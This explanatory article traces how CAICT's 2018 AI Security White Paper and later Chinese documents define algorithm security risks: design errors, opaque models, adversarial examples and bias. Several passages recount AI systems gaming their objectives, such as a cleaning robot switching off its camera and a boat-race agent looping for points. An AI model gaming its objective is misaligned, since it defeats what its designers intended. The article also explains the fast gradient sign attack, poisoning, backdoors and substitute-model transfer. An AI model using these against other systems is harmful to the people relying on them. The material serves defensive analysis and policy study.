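# Algorithm security risk in the CAICT AI Security White Paper of 2018

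## What is the white paper, and what does it mean by algorithm security risk?

The *AI Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) is a Chinese study of the risks of artificial intelligence and its uses in security work. The Security Research Institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published it in September 2018. The paper sorts AI risks into six types. One of them, algorithm security risk (算法安全风险), is harm that comes from an AI algorithm's design or from how it reaches decisions. This type covers four problems: design errors, decisions that nobody can explain, inputs altered to fool a model, and hidden bias.

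CAICT dates from 1957 and answers directly to MIIT. Lingua Sinica, a site about Chinese-language media, says CAICT plays a central part in shaping national strategies, policies and standards, and in testing and certification. China's binding rules on AI come mainly from another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. CAICT's white papers are advice that companies can legally ignore, but Matt Sheehan calls CAICT influential in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022). He observes that people often take its views for those of MIIT, though at the time MIIT's leadership had not issued its own policy document on the "trustworthy AI" that CAICT was promoting. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), Sheehan says MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and bodies such as CAICT do much of the technical work that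 supports them.

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows step by step. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. The finished function is the model. The objective function defines a good fit as a quantity that the training algorithm tries to maximise or minimise. For example, a bank might train a model on ten years of old loans to minimise the share of wrong predictions about repayment. That objective does not require the model to treat two neighbourhoods alike, explain its predictions, or withstand manipulation by an applicant who has worked out which answers raise the score. Developers have to add those requirements separately, and often they do not know how.

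### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety means the prevention of harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that *anquan* can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international discussion, to the cybersecurity of models, or to the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a pledge on AI *anquan*, signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms in December 2024, as a case where foreign readers mistakenly assumed that the two sides had the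 same worries.

The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "security" or "safety". DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, used "security" in CAICT's paper and "safety" in a Chinese standards document from the same year. The usual English name, "algorithm security risk", is slightly misleading because only one of the four failures, the altered input, requires an attacker.

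### Three parts, six risks

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) includes the white paper's overview and closing recommendations but omits the chapter that discusses each risk separately. The overview describes AI as immature, because its algorithms are hard to explain and depend heavily on data, and as open to misuse, but also as useful for defending networks and keeping public order. CAICT's project team used this assessment to develop a framework with three dimensions. Risks are the harm that AI may do. Applications are the uses of AI for security, including intrusion detection, fraud control, censorship of online content and the monitoring of public opinion. Management consists of laws, standards, technical tools, assessments, trained staff and a "controllable" industry. The inclusion of censorship among the benefits suggests how broad the term *anquan* is.

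The risk dimension contains the six types.

| Risk type | What CAICT's team placed under it |
|---|---|
| Network security | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in infrastructure and in learning frameworks (the software with which developers build models); malicious uses of AI |
| Data security | Bias in training data, tampering with data, leaks of private data |
| Algorithm security | Problems of design and decision, black boxes, defects in models |
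| Information security | AI in the spread of information; the content that smart products carry |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, damage to ethics, physical injury |
| National security | Risks to the military and to the political system |

The list classifies risks in two ways. The network, data, algorithm and information types mostly identify the part of a system where the trouble starts, whereas the societal and national types identify who is harmed. If a self-driving car misreads a sign and injures someone, the event falls under both the algorithm and societal types. The team seems to have accepted this overlap, since it expected risks in cyberspace to affect society more and more directly as AI merged with the rest of the economy. The same team's 2019 CAICT white paper on AI and data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, cites the 2018 paper as the team's own work and repeats the scheme,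 attributing the risks to the limits of the technology and the breadth of its use.

The definition of algorithm security risk takes up a single sentence. It refers to "algorithm design and decision-related security issues in the technical layer", and adds black-box algorithms and defects in models. The technical layer is the middle one of three, between the base on which AI runs and the applications that people use. Two of the four failures are plain in that sentence:

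- A design error is a fault in what the developers built or in the goal they set, so that the system does harm without anyone having tampered with it.
- A black box is a model whose reasons for a decision nobody can read from its inner workings.

The other two come out more clearly in the recommendations, where the team complains of deep learning's poor robustness and of "algorithmic discrimination":

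- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. "Defects in models" is presumably its place in the definition.
- Algorithmic bias is a systematically worse or unfair result for some group of people.

The boundary between data security and algorithm security is unclear in the case of bias. The team filed bias in training data under data security but treated discrimination by algorithms as a problem of algorithms. In practice these are often the same event. If an employer trains a hiring model on records from years in which managers turned women away, the fault enters with the data, the training algorithm works as intended, and the harm appears only when the model ranks the next applicants. One auditor could look for this fault in the data set and another in the model's decisions, and the overview contains no rule for deciding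 whose job it is. Some overlap is tolerable in a scheme of this kind, but anyone who wants to write separate standards for data and for algorithms has to decide where one ends and the other begins. In 2019 the team moved the boundary again and discussed adversarial examples, too, as a matter of data security.

### The documents around it

These concerns predate the 2018 white paper. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan is mainly a programme for building an industry, but it also discusses risk. CAICT quotes its call for stronger data security and privacy protection, and for heavier penalties when firms abuse data, invade privacy or violate ethics. The plan also called for a framework of AI standards based on security, availability, interoperability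 and traceability. These passages concern data and conduct more than the behaviour of algorithms.

A closer predecessor, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018版）* (2018), appeared in January 2018. CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, is another think tank under MIIT, and it wrote this white paper on AI standardization with some thirty universities and companies, including Huawei, Tencent and IBM's Chinese arm. The passage on safety, ethics and privacy, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) includes, describes three of CAICT's four failures without using CAICT's names for them, and omits the fourth, deliberate attacks on a model. According to the passage, an AI system decides without further instructions once it is started, so its decisions may have consequences that its designers did not foresee. Because its initial settings shape what it pursues, its design goals have to agree with the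 interests and morals of most people. People should also know how and why a system reached a decision, such as why a neural network gave one output and not another, since otherwise nobody can assign liability. The example of bias is a university admissions model that learns from past decisions that discriminated by sex and may make the discrimination worse with every round.

Attack is the whole subject of Huawei's *AI Security White Paper*, which the telecommunications company issued in October 2018, a month after CAICT's. Huawei set out to protect the integrity and confidentiality of models and data, and described four ways to violate them:

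- In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it; adversarial examples belong here.
- In poisoning, the attacker slips bad examples into the training data. Huawei cites an experiment on a model that recommends drug doses, where 8 percent of malicious data changed the suggested dose by 75 percent for half of the patients.
- A backdoor is a hidden trigger inside a model, which behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern.
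- In extraction, the attacker queries a model again and again in order to copy it or to recover its training data.

Huawei attributes these weaknesses to one root cause, the lack of explainability in machine learning. This is right about backdoors, because a neural network has many parameters and no source code to inspect, so a planted trigger is hard to find. It explains evasion less well, because small, well-chosen changes to the input can also fool simple linear models whose weights are all visible. CAICT's team offered a different explanation in 2019, that models learn statistical associations in their data but not causes.

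CAICT's category is broader than the list of attacks in Huawei's paper. The admissions model involves none of those attacks, since the records are genuine, nobody poisoned them and the model contains no trigger, but women still lose places. Huawei's list would not cover a badly chosen objective function either. CAICT's category includes both cases. It also counts opacity as a risk in its own right, whereas Huawei treats it as the condition that lets attackers in. An organisation that looked only for attackers would miss most of what CAICT put under algorithm security.

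With a narrower scope, Huawei could match each attack with a stage of development and with particular defences, such as filtering training data against poisoning, and could acknowledge that the known defences against evasion work only in specific scenarios. CAICT's broader overview has no such detail. It groups together four problems that all lie in the algorithm but have different causes and probably need different remedies.

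### What CAICT recommended for algorithms

The white paper closes with eight groups of suggestions, many of them about industry, talent and public opinion. The most concrete one for algorithms is that research institutes, companies and independent assessors write security requirements for training algorithms and decision models. These would be part of a series of standards that also covered network, data and application security, which developers would use as a common reference when designing and testing products. In China, much of this work falls to TC260, the national committee for information security standards (now cybersecurity), which operates under the CAC. The committee surveyed the field a year later in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*.

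Standards are of little use without a way to check them, so the white paper also recommends shared libraries of test samples, tools for developers, a public platform for security testing and certification, a register of expert evaluators, and the capacity for third-party assessment. These are sensible proposals for failures that show up only when someone tries a model on difficult inputs. CAICT does this kind of work itself, and by November 2021 it was issuing certificates for facial recognition systems. Sheehan warned that such schemes could either speed up progress on interpretability or become a way for officials to extract fees. The 2018 recommendations do not settle which would happen, since they set no pass mark for robustness, no test for bias and no degree of explanation that a developer must reach.

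The AI Security White Paper says existing rules do not clearly define who is liable in the design, production, sale and use of AI systems, and it calls for legislation that covers unfair outcomes as well as accidents. It suggests trial supervision of recommendation systems, automated driving, service robots and smart homes. It also lists basic algorithms, along with sensors and chips, among the technologies China should master for itself so that foreign suppliers cannot cut it off. In that passage, "secure" mainly concerns dependence on other countries rather than wrong decisions.

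In 2018, CAICT regarded the core of algorithm security risk as an unsolved scientific problem. The white paper named four bottlenecks of deep learning: poor robustness, a lack of explanations, incomplete information, and weak adaptation to uncertain environments. It proposed that Chinese institutions work on them with researchers abroad, through joint exchanges and research centres outside China, and take part in the international standards committees on trustworthy AI. CAICT hoped that newer techniques such as transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task for another, would help to reduce discrimination and make black-box models easier to understand.

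## How do the four failures arise?

DigiChina did not translate the 2018 chapter on risks. The closest substitute is *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework") by 魏 (Wei Liang), 魏 (Wei Wei) and colleagues (2020), from the same CAICT institute with Baidu, Tencent and other partners. It dates from December 2020, so the 2018 chapter may have used other examples and divided the subject differently, for instance by treating noisy training data as a separate problem.

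### An objective that leaves something out

魏 and colleagues wrote that an algorithm's design or implementation may miss the designer's intended goal, and that uncontrollable behaviour may follow. Their only example is a wrong objective function, which leads an algorithm to harm its surroundings while carrying out a task.

The White Paper does not explain how this kind of failure arises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) does, using an imaginary robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose the designer subtracts one point for every second the robot takes. The direct route, through the vase, takes 10 seconds, and the way round takes 12. Training will favour the direct route, which scores −10 rather than −12, because the objective does not count the vase. More data or a better training algorithm would not help, since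 breaking the vase is the best result under that objective. A 5-point penalty for breaking the vase would lower the direct route's score to −15, so training would favour the way round. But the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and no designer can list every possible harm in advance.

Amodei and colleagues showed why the obvious general remedy, penalising any change to the environment, is hard to apply. If the penalty grows as the room departs from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with what it would have been had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is holding a heavy box. The designer could also penalise influence, measured by how precisely the robot's actions control what happens later. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a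 million homes counts as a single bit, the same as any other yes-or-no choice. The robot might even reduce its penalty by breaking the vase now, because it would then be unable to break it later.

The vase is only one way for a system to go wrong. The paper sorts accidents into three groups:

- The designer writes down a wrong objective. The robot may damage things that the objective omits, or it may find a cheap way to score. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera.
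- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- The objective is right, but the robot learns badly or from poor data. It may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits from an office on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

CAICT's example belongs to the first group and looks very much like the vase example, but the resemblance does not show borrowing. 魏 and colleagues give no source for it, although they footnote foreign papers elsewhere, and wrong objective functions were a familiar topic by 2020. The difference in detail still matters in practice, because an auditor who reads the objective function may notice what it omits but will find nothing wrong there if the problem lies in the training data or the cost of checking.

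Real systems have failed in similar ways. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-race game that gave points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The agent steered its boat in circles and hit the same targets over and over. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes a much graver case. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model failed to classify her properly because she was not near a crosswalk. The design error seems to have been an assumption about where people walk rather than a badly chosen reward, and nobody had tampered with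 the car.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) places problems of this kind under "specification", alongside the categories of robustness and assurance. Developers find many such problems only by trying a system in a wide range of situations. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that testing and evaluation were harder for AI than for traditional network and data security, and that defences were still at an exploratory stage. This general judgement does not measure design errors, but it gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

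### Weights that give no reasons

People cannot explain why a deep neural network made a decision, understand how it works internally, or locate its faults. 魏 and colleagues therefore called explainability a foundation of AI security.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values per pixel. If the first layer had 1,000 units and each took in the whole image, that layer alone would have about 150 million weights. Practical image models reuse weights to save space, but they still have millions.

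Anyone who has the model's file can read every weight, but the weights don't explain why the model produced a given output. Training adjusts all of them a little at a time to reduce the error, and nothing in this procedure ties a particular weight to a concept such as income or a face. A weight also means little by itself. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, the numbers stored in those places change but the model's outputs stay the same. By contrast, a simple loan score might have five weights, one of which subtracts 40 points for each missed payment. A loan officer can tell an applicant what that weight does and how to improve the score.

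Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy. A bank may refuse to publish a simple scoring rule that its own staff understand, while another may publish every weight of a neural network and its customers still won't understand how it works. A duty to disclose would solve only the first bank's problem.

When an AI system fails, it can be hard to establish the cause and who is liable. Suppose a network turns down a loan applicant, who then sues. The applicant's records may have contained a mistake, the developer may have trained the model on a poor objective, or the bank may have used it on customers unlike those in the training data. A different party would be at fault in each case, but the refusal alone doesn't show which. 魏 and colleagues concluded that traditional security audits could not trace the causes of AI incidents or the parties responsible. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical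 challenges in AI* attributes the difficulty to the way algorithms turn data into evidence for a conclusion, which then triggers an action. Because the software does this in complex and partly autonomous ways, people, organisations and technology can all contribute to one failure.

Chinese scholars still consider this problem unresolved. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu of the Central Party School in Beijing proposed transparency as the answer to the difficulty of assigning liability after AI accidents. Weng's scheme would cover the algorithm, the flow of data, and the interaction between people and machines. Including the last two is useful because institutions can record who supplied the data and who approved a decision even when nobody can explain the model. Those records could settle some lawsuits, but the applicant still would not learn from them why the score was low.

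### Small changes that add up

An attacker can use adversarial examples without breaking into anything. Zhejiang University's slide deck *专题2 人工智能及其安全*, from a course on AI security, describes a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a green light after someone slightly alters the sign. 魏 and colleagues wrote that these inputs can cause wrong outputs in safety-critical uses such as medicine and driverless cars.

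The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest ways to make an adversarial example:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows, for each input number, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the step. The attacker therefore moves every input number by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss.

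A linear model shows why this works. Its score is the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Take the image with 150,528 input numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001. With ε = 0.01, which is less than three steps on the usual 255-step colour scale, each change shifts the score by only 0.00001 on average. But all the shifts go the same way, so together they come to

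0.01 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.5.

If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, a change in score from −0.5 to 1.0 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 38 to 73 percent.

Random noise of the same size would hardly matter. If every weight had an absolute size of exactly 0.001 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the shifts would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.004, nearly 400 times smaller. A model can therefore do well on grainy or slightly blurred pictures and still fail against an attacker. Ordinary tests measure how often the model errs on inputs that turn up by chance, which almost never include adversarial examples.

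Deep networks are not linear, but their scores often change roughly linearly over small enough distances, and the attacker can compute the gradient in the same way that the training algorithm does. When CAICT's white paper appeared, researchers had not settled on an explanation for adversarial examples. A Chinese review, *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御* (2018), lists both extreme non-linearity and linearity among the proposed causes, as well as high-dimensional inputs and insufficient regularisation (too little restraint on how closely a model fits its training data). *Adversarial Attacks in Artificial Intelligence* (易, 王 and colleagues, 2018) gives the main cause as a mismatch between the model's boundary between classes and the real one. Any classifier error involves such a mismatch, so this describes the problem more than it explains it. The arithmetic above favours linearity and high dimension, because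 with 100 inputs and the same weights, the score would move by only 0.001.

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. The formula requires the gradient, which an outsider cannot compute without the model's weights. But adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, so an attacker can build a substitute model, find examples that fool it, and use them on the real target.

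Of the four failures, adversarial examples have attracted the most research. In November 2020, 魏 and colleagues counted 17,370 papers on them, against 10,300 on explaining models. Their list of seven popular research topics did not include wrong objectives or bias. This work has not closed the gap between attack and defence. In *第一类投毒攻击及其特征分析* (2025), Wang Pengbo, Chen Sizhe and Huang Xiaolin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University made image classifiers misjudge pictures and got past the main existing defences. Their attack adds examples to the training data, with labels that still match the pictures, rather than altering inputs to a finished model, so it is evidence about a related weakness. But it also exploits the way networks learn features, and it worked on three widely used types of network.

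### Errors that an average hides

魏 and colleagues attribute bias to unbalanced training data and mistakes in the algorithm's design, and say it does harm in automated lending and hiring. Their evidence of imbalance is weak. They cite three image collections that MIT researchers found to be severely unbalanced, but the "LT" in all three names stands for "long-tailed", and researchers had made these versions unbalanced on purpose to study the problem. Facial recognition is a better example. The Scientific American commentary *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* notes that systems trained mainly on photos of white men are poor at identifying women and people with darker skin.

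Developers can miss such a fault because they usually look at the average. Suppose that 95 percent of cases come from a large group, for which the model errs 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent from a small group, for which it errs 30 percent of the time. The total error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

In a test of 1,000 cases, the model makes 34 mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 96.6 percent. But 15 of those mistakes are among the 50 people in the small group.

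The average also affects training. A change to the model might halve the small group's error to 15 percent and raise the large group's from 2 to 3 percent. The average error would then rise from 3.4 to 3.6 percent, so a training algorithm that minimises it would reject the change. If the developer had weighted both groups equally, the average would have fallen from 16 to 9 percent and the algorithm would have accepted the change. This can happen even if no one is prejudiced and the data is entirely accurate.

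Xu Meng, a philosopher at Wuhan University, argues in *在伦理之前* that dependence on data, bias and the black box are inherent technical defects of machine learning. On this view, critics should discuss them as technical problems before passing moral judgement. Xu is right that unequal errors can arise without bad intentions, but at least part of this bias is a design decision, because a person chose to minimise the average error over all cases when another objective was available.

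Breaking the results down by group reveals the 30 percent if the developer knows who belongs to which group, but it does not reveal every kind of bias. The admissions model in CESI's white paper could match the university's past decisions equally well for both sexes and still be unfair, because those decisions serve as the correct answers. Discovering this requires checking whether the past decisions were fair.

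Some people do not show up in the error rate. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) describes systems that return no meaningful prediction for a person because they have too little data about that person. Tucker, an economist at MIT, wants regulators to treat this exclusion as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination. The paper is a policy proposal and does not count the people affected. With the numbers above, if the system returned no answer for the small group, the measured error would drop from 3.4 to 2 percent only because the system had stopped serving that group.

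### Why opacity makes the others harder to find

Opacity rarely harms anyone by itself, but it makes the other three failures harder to detect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *面向机器学习模型安全的测试与修复* that a slight fluctuation in the output of a single neuron can produce a completely different result. Because researchers do not understand these weaknesses well and cannot see how a model works, they struggle to identify or locate the risks in advance.

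After the designer of the cleaning robot adds a penalty for broken vases, the robot may stop breaking them in every test. It may have learned to avoid fragile objects, or only tall blue shapes, if all the test vases were tall and blue. If the designer cannot read the weights to check, the difference appears when the robot first encounters a short white vase. A hiring model that is not given applicants' sex poses the same problem, because it may have learned to infer it from their hobbies or schools. Adversarial examples are harder still to test for, because testers cannot try them all. Even if each of the 150,528 numbers in an image could only go up or down by a fixed step, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 altered versions.

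A readable model would make these faults easier to find but could still have them. A bank's lending rule could fit on a single page and still be wrong about 30 percent of a small group.

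## How did CAICT and TC260 rework the category from 2019 to 2021?

CAICT and TC260 reclassified the four failures in four documents over the next three years. CAICT published a white paper on AI data security in August 2019. TC260 followed in October with a white paper on AI security standards, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated into English as *AI Security Standardization White Paper* (2019). CAICT issued its AI Security Framework in December 2020 and its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written with the research academy of the e-commerce company JD, in 2021.

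| Failure | CAICT on data, August 2019 | TC260, October 2019 | CAICT's framework, December 2020 | CAICT on trustworthy AI, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design error | No entry | Closest match under infrastructure | A risk of design and development, with no defence of its own | No core quality of its own |
| Black box | No entry | A danger in algorithm models | Explainability, an algorithm defence | Explainability |
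| Adversarial example | Abnormal data at run time | An attack that exploits weak robustness | Defences for the service, the algorithm and the data | Stability |
| Bias | A data risk | A danger in algorithm models | Defences for the algorithm and the data | Fairness |

### Two failures become data problems

CAICT's data white paper lists nine data risks. Four, such as poisoned training data, threaten AI systems themselves, and five, such as excessive collection of personal data, come from using AI. The first group includes adversarial examples, which the paper classes as abnormal data at run time, when a finished model is in use, and the second includes bias. The paper doesn't list wrong objectives or unreadable models, presumably because neither is a fault in data.

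Adversarial examples are an odd fit here, because CAICT blamed them on the algorithm, which learns correlations and not causes. In one of its cases, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found in April 2019 that a printed pattern could hide a person from an AI video surveillance system. The camera in such a case works properly and records the scene accurately, so the data is "abnormal" only in that the model handles it badly.

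Correlation explains part of this. A detector learns whatever pixel patterns accompany the label "person" in its training examples, and a printed pattern can disrupt those without covering the person. But correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because small changes also add up when all of a model's inputs are genuine causes of what it predicts.

The same entry also covers unusual inputs that nobody planned. CAICT's example is a fatal crash in which Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky. CAICT blamed such failures on gaps in the labelled data and on test data that resembles the training data too closely. The entry therefore combines attacks with accidents, which the word *anquan* allows. The two need different precautions. More varied photographs of trucks might have helped Tesla's system recognise the truck, but they would not stop someone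 from designing a new pattern to fool the model after it is finished.

On bias, CAICT noted that Chinese internet data mostly reflects young adults in developed regions and does not represent remote areas, the old or the poor well. It gave two American cases. Hiring software from Kronos made it harder for ethnic minorities, women and people with a history of mental illness to find work. ZAML, a credit-scoring platform from Zest, judged people by their online behaviour and wrongly marked down immigrants who were not fluent in English. CAICT cited no source for either case and did not show that training data was at fault. The ZAML error could equally have come from the design choice to judge credit by online behaviour.

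### TC260 returns them to the algorithm

TC260's white paper came from its working group on big data security, according to CSET (2019). SESEC (2020), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported that 29 companies and institutions took part, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University, and that the paper officially launched on 27 December 2019.

The committee separated attacks from the weaknesses they exploit. It listed adversarial examples as an attack, alongside poisoning and model theft, and weak robustness as a "hidden danger" of algorithm models, alongside bias and black-box opacity. This is tidier than CAICT's arrangement because weak robustness can cause an accident without an attacker, such as when the light or camera angle changes, and a developer can test for it before anyone attacks.

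In CSET's translation, the committee also warns of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It cites research in which more accurate models were generally less robust, with robustness falling in line with the logarithm of the error rate. Under such a relation, cutting errors from 20 to 10 percent reduces robustness as much as cutting them from 10 to 5. A buyer who chooses a model only for its accuracy may therefore get one that is easier to fool.

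TC260 attributed the black box to the "emergence" and "autonomy" of neural networks. Emergence means that simple rules together produce complex behaviour that no single part determines. Autonomy means that a deep learning algorithm can "learn and evolve" from unlabelled data without a programmer's intervention. The passage does not mention systems that improve or redesign themselves. Emergence reasonably explains why reading one weight at a time reveals so little. Autonomy explains the black box less well, because an algorithm can also learn a small decision tree from data without help, and people can read the result.

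TC260 listed bias under algorithm models, even though it traced bias partly to data. A developer may be prejudiced, or may unknowingly use a skewed training set, for example one whose records were picked by hand rather than at random. The discussion of algorithms omits wrong objectives. The closest passages are under infrastructure, where the committee mentioned situations that designers never considered and systems that keep learning after release. That placement is odd, because a badly chosen objective can run on hardware that has no faults.

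The committee then paired bias with fairness, black boxes with explicability and transparency, and flaws in algorithms with robustness. It regarded AI security as part of cybersecurity, whose traditional aims are to keep data confidential, intact and available. Those aims do not cover unfair decisions, so the list needed additions. Under TC260's definition, fairness requires diverse design teams and representative data. These requirements concern how people build a system, so a developer could meet them without measuring whom the system rejects.

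China already had security standards for uses such as fingerprint and iris recognition but few for AI in general. TC260 proposed a system of standards in six parts, one of which covers data, algorithms and models. A standard on the trustworthiness of models would set requirements for robustness, protection against attack, explainability, bias and recovery in extreme situations. Separate standards would set out how to evaluate whether an algorithm meets them. The committee wanted the security requirements first, then indicators and assessment rules. By December 2020 it was drafting a standard for assessing machine-learning algorithms.

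The closing recommendations name seven standards to prioritise, including one on the trustworthiness of machine-learning models. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, has a separate entry for these recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024). TC260 wanted to set the order of work according to urgent needs and security incidents. This is practical, but it probably favours obvious failures, such as crashes and hacks, over those that may never cause a noticeable incident, such as a lender turning down reliable applicants from a small group for years.

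### A framework for companies

CAICT limited its 2020 framework to endogenous security (内生安全), meaning risks that come from the technology itself. It left misuse, such as political deepfakes, mainly to law and regulators. This narrower scope moved the four failures from one heading among six to near the centre of the subject.

CAICT assigned the risks to eight stages of an AI system's life cycle, taken from an International Organization for Standardization project: conception, design and development, verification, deployment, operation, continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement. Weak robustness, opacity, bias and wrong objectives arise in design and development. During verification, testers may miss earlier problems. Adversarial attacks occur during operation. One successful attack can therefore involve three stages, and a company that investigates only the operation stage will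 overlook the other two.

The framework gives algorithms five kinds of defence:

- **Robustness.** In adversarial training, developers make adversarial examples against their own model and add them to the training data. In randomisation, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers, so that a small deliberate change has less influence. Regularisation penalises a model during training for reacting sharply to small changes.
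- **Fairness.** Developers can build a fairness condition into training or adjust a finished model's decisions afterwards.
- **Explainability.** They can choose a readable model, such as a decision tree, or explain a complex one. One method trains a smaller model to imitate it. Another measures how much each input affected a particular decision.
- **Intellectual-property protection.** An owner can train a model to give a telltale answer to specially marked inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy.
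- **Evaluation.** Testers can add noise or fog to images, attack the model themselves, or compare its performance across groups of people.

Intellectual-property protection addresses none of the four failures. It protects a model's owner but does little for the people it is used to assess. CAICT knew of no quantitative way to measure explainability, so testers still had to judge whether an explanation seemed clear to them. None of the five defences deals directly with a wrong objective. Elsewhere CAICT recommended checking whether a system's aims are legal and ethical, and handing control to a person when the model's confidence is low. But a system with a lawful aim can still have a badly written objective, and the model can produce high-confidence outputs based on it.

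CAICT also ranked companies' capabilities in five levels, which it adapted from a cybersecurity model that Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the SANS Institute, published in 2015. Each level builds on the one before, is harder to reach and gives a lower return on investment.

1. **Architecture security** means building protection into the system, for instance through adversarial training, readable models and repairs to faulty software.
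2. **Passive defence** adds protection around the finished system. A detector might smooth each incoming image and run the model on both versions, because a large difference between the answers suggests an adversarial example.
3. **Active defence** brings in specialists who monitor the system continuously, investigate incidents, restore service and try to predict new threats.
4. **Threat intelligence** means collecting and analysing information about threats and using it to update the defences.
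5. **Counter-offence** means tracing attackers and taking legal action against them.

Although the document was meant to guide companies, CAICT admitted that existing technology could support only two of its five levels, architecture security and passive defence. The other three were still research goals that companies could not buy, and they needed advances in theory and technology from universities and industry. CAICT also wrote that companies invested little in AI security and that most of the techniques were still in academic research or small trials.

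The ladder also suits attacks much better than it suits other failures. Threat intelligence and legal action are useless against a lender's own biased model, since there is no attacker to study or sue. Monitoring could reveal the bias if the specialists broke the results down by group. But most of the work on bias, opacity and wrong objectives belongs to architecture security, so the higher levels would add little for those failures even if the technology for them became available.

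### From failures to qualities

In its 2021 white paper, CAICT named stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues of trustworthy AI. These are roughly the opposites of adversarial examples, the black box and bias. TC260 had already paired these risks and qualities in 2019, but CAICT focused on the qualities and linked them to the principles of the G20, which endorsed trustworthy AI in June 2019. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) described the white paper as China's first high-profile paper on trustworthy AI.

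The risks had changed little. *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021), a China Daily article on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, lists insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions that stem from data among the risks in the paper. By this account, bias was again a matter of data, less than a year after the framework had set out defences against it for both data and algorithms.

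Testers can measure some qualities by degree, which is a practical advantage. They can report that a model still recognises 90 percent of faces in fog, but they cannot prove that no input will ever fool it. However, the three core qualities leave out the purpose of the system. The cleaning robot that drives through a vase could do so reliably, for a reason that anyone can understand, and equally in every customer's home. CAICT also wanted AI to be controllable and reliable, which comes closer to addressing the problem, but a customer with full control of a robot may still notice the wrong objective only after the vase is broken.

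### Where do adversarial examples and bias belong?

The disagreement over adversarial examples is mostly about what the categories are for. The attacker alters data, the weakness is in the model, and the damage occurs in a service that uses it. CAICT's framework recommends defences at all three points: detection in the service, adversarial training for the algorithm, and compression or repair of suspicious inputs for the data. Even in this framework, the categories overlap. CAICT filed adversarial training under the algorithm, although it works by adding data. It also filed limits on how much training data one user may supply under the algorithm. Those limits defend against attacks like the four in 2017 and 2018 that tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter with false reports. The overlap does a company no harm as long as somebody is responsible for each defence.

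Bias is harder to classify because people also disagree about what counts as a cure. Xu (2026), in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, traces bias to three sources: the data, the developer and the algorithm. The case for calling it primarily a technical defect rests on the algorithm. To predict anything, an algorithm that learns from examples has to weight some features more than others and assume something about how the world is structured. Even a balanced data set does not remove that need. Xu concludes that most algorithmic bias is morally neutral, that discrimination begins when people act on biased results without reviewing them, and that ethics should deal with the consequences instead of demanding an unbiased algorithm.

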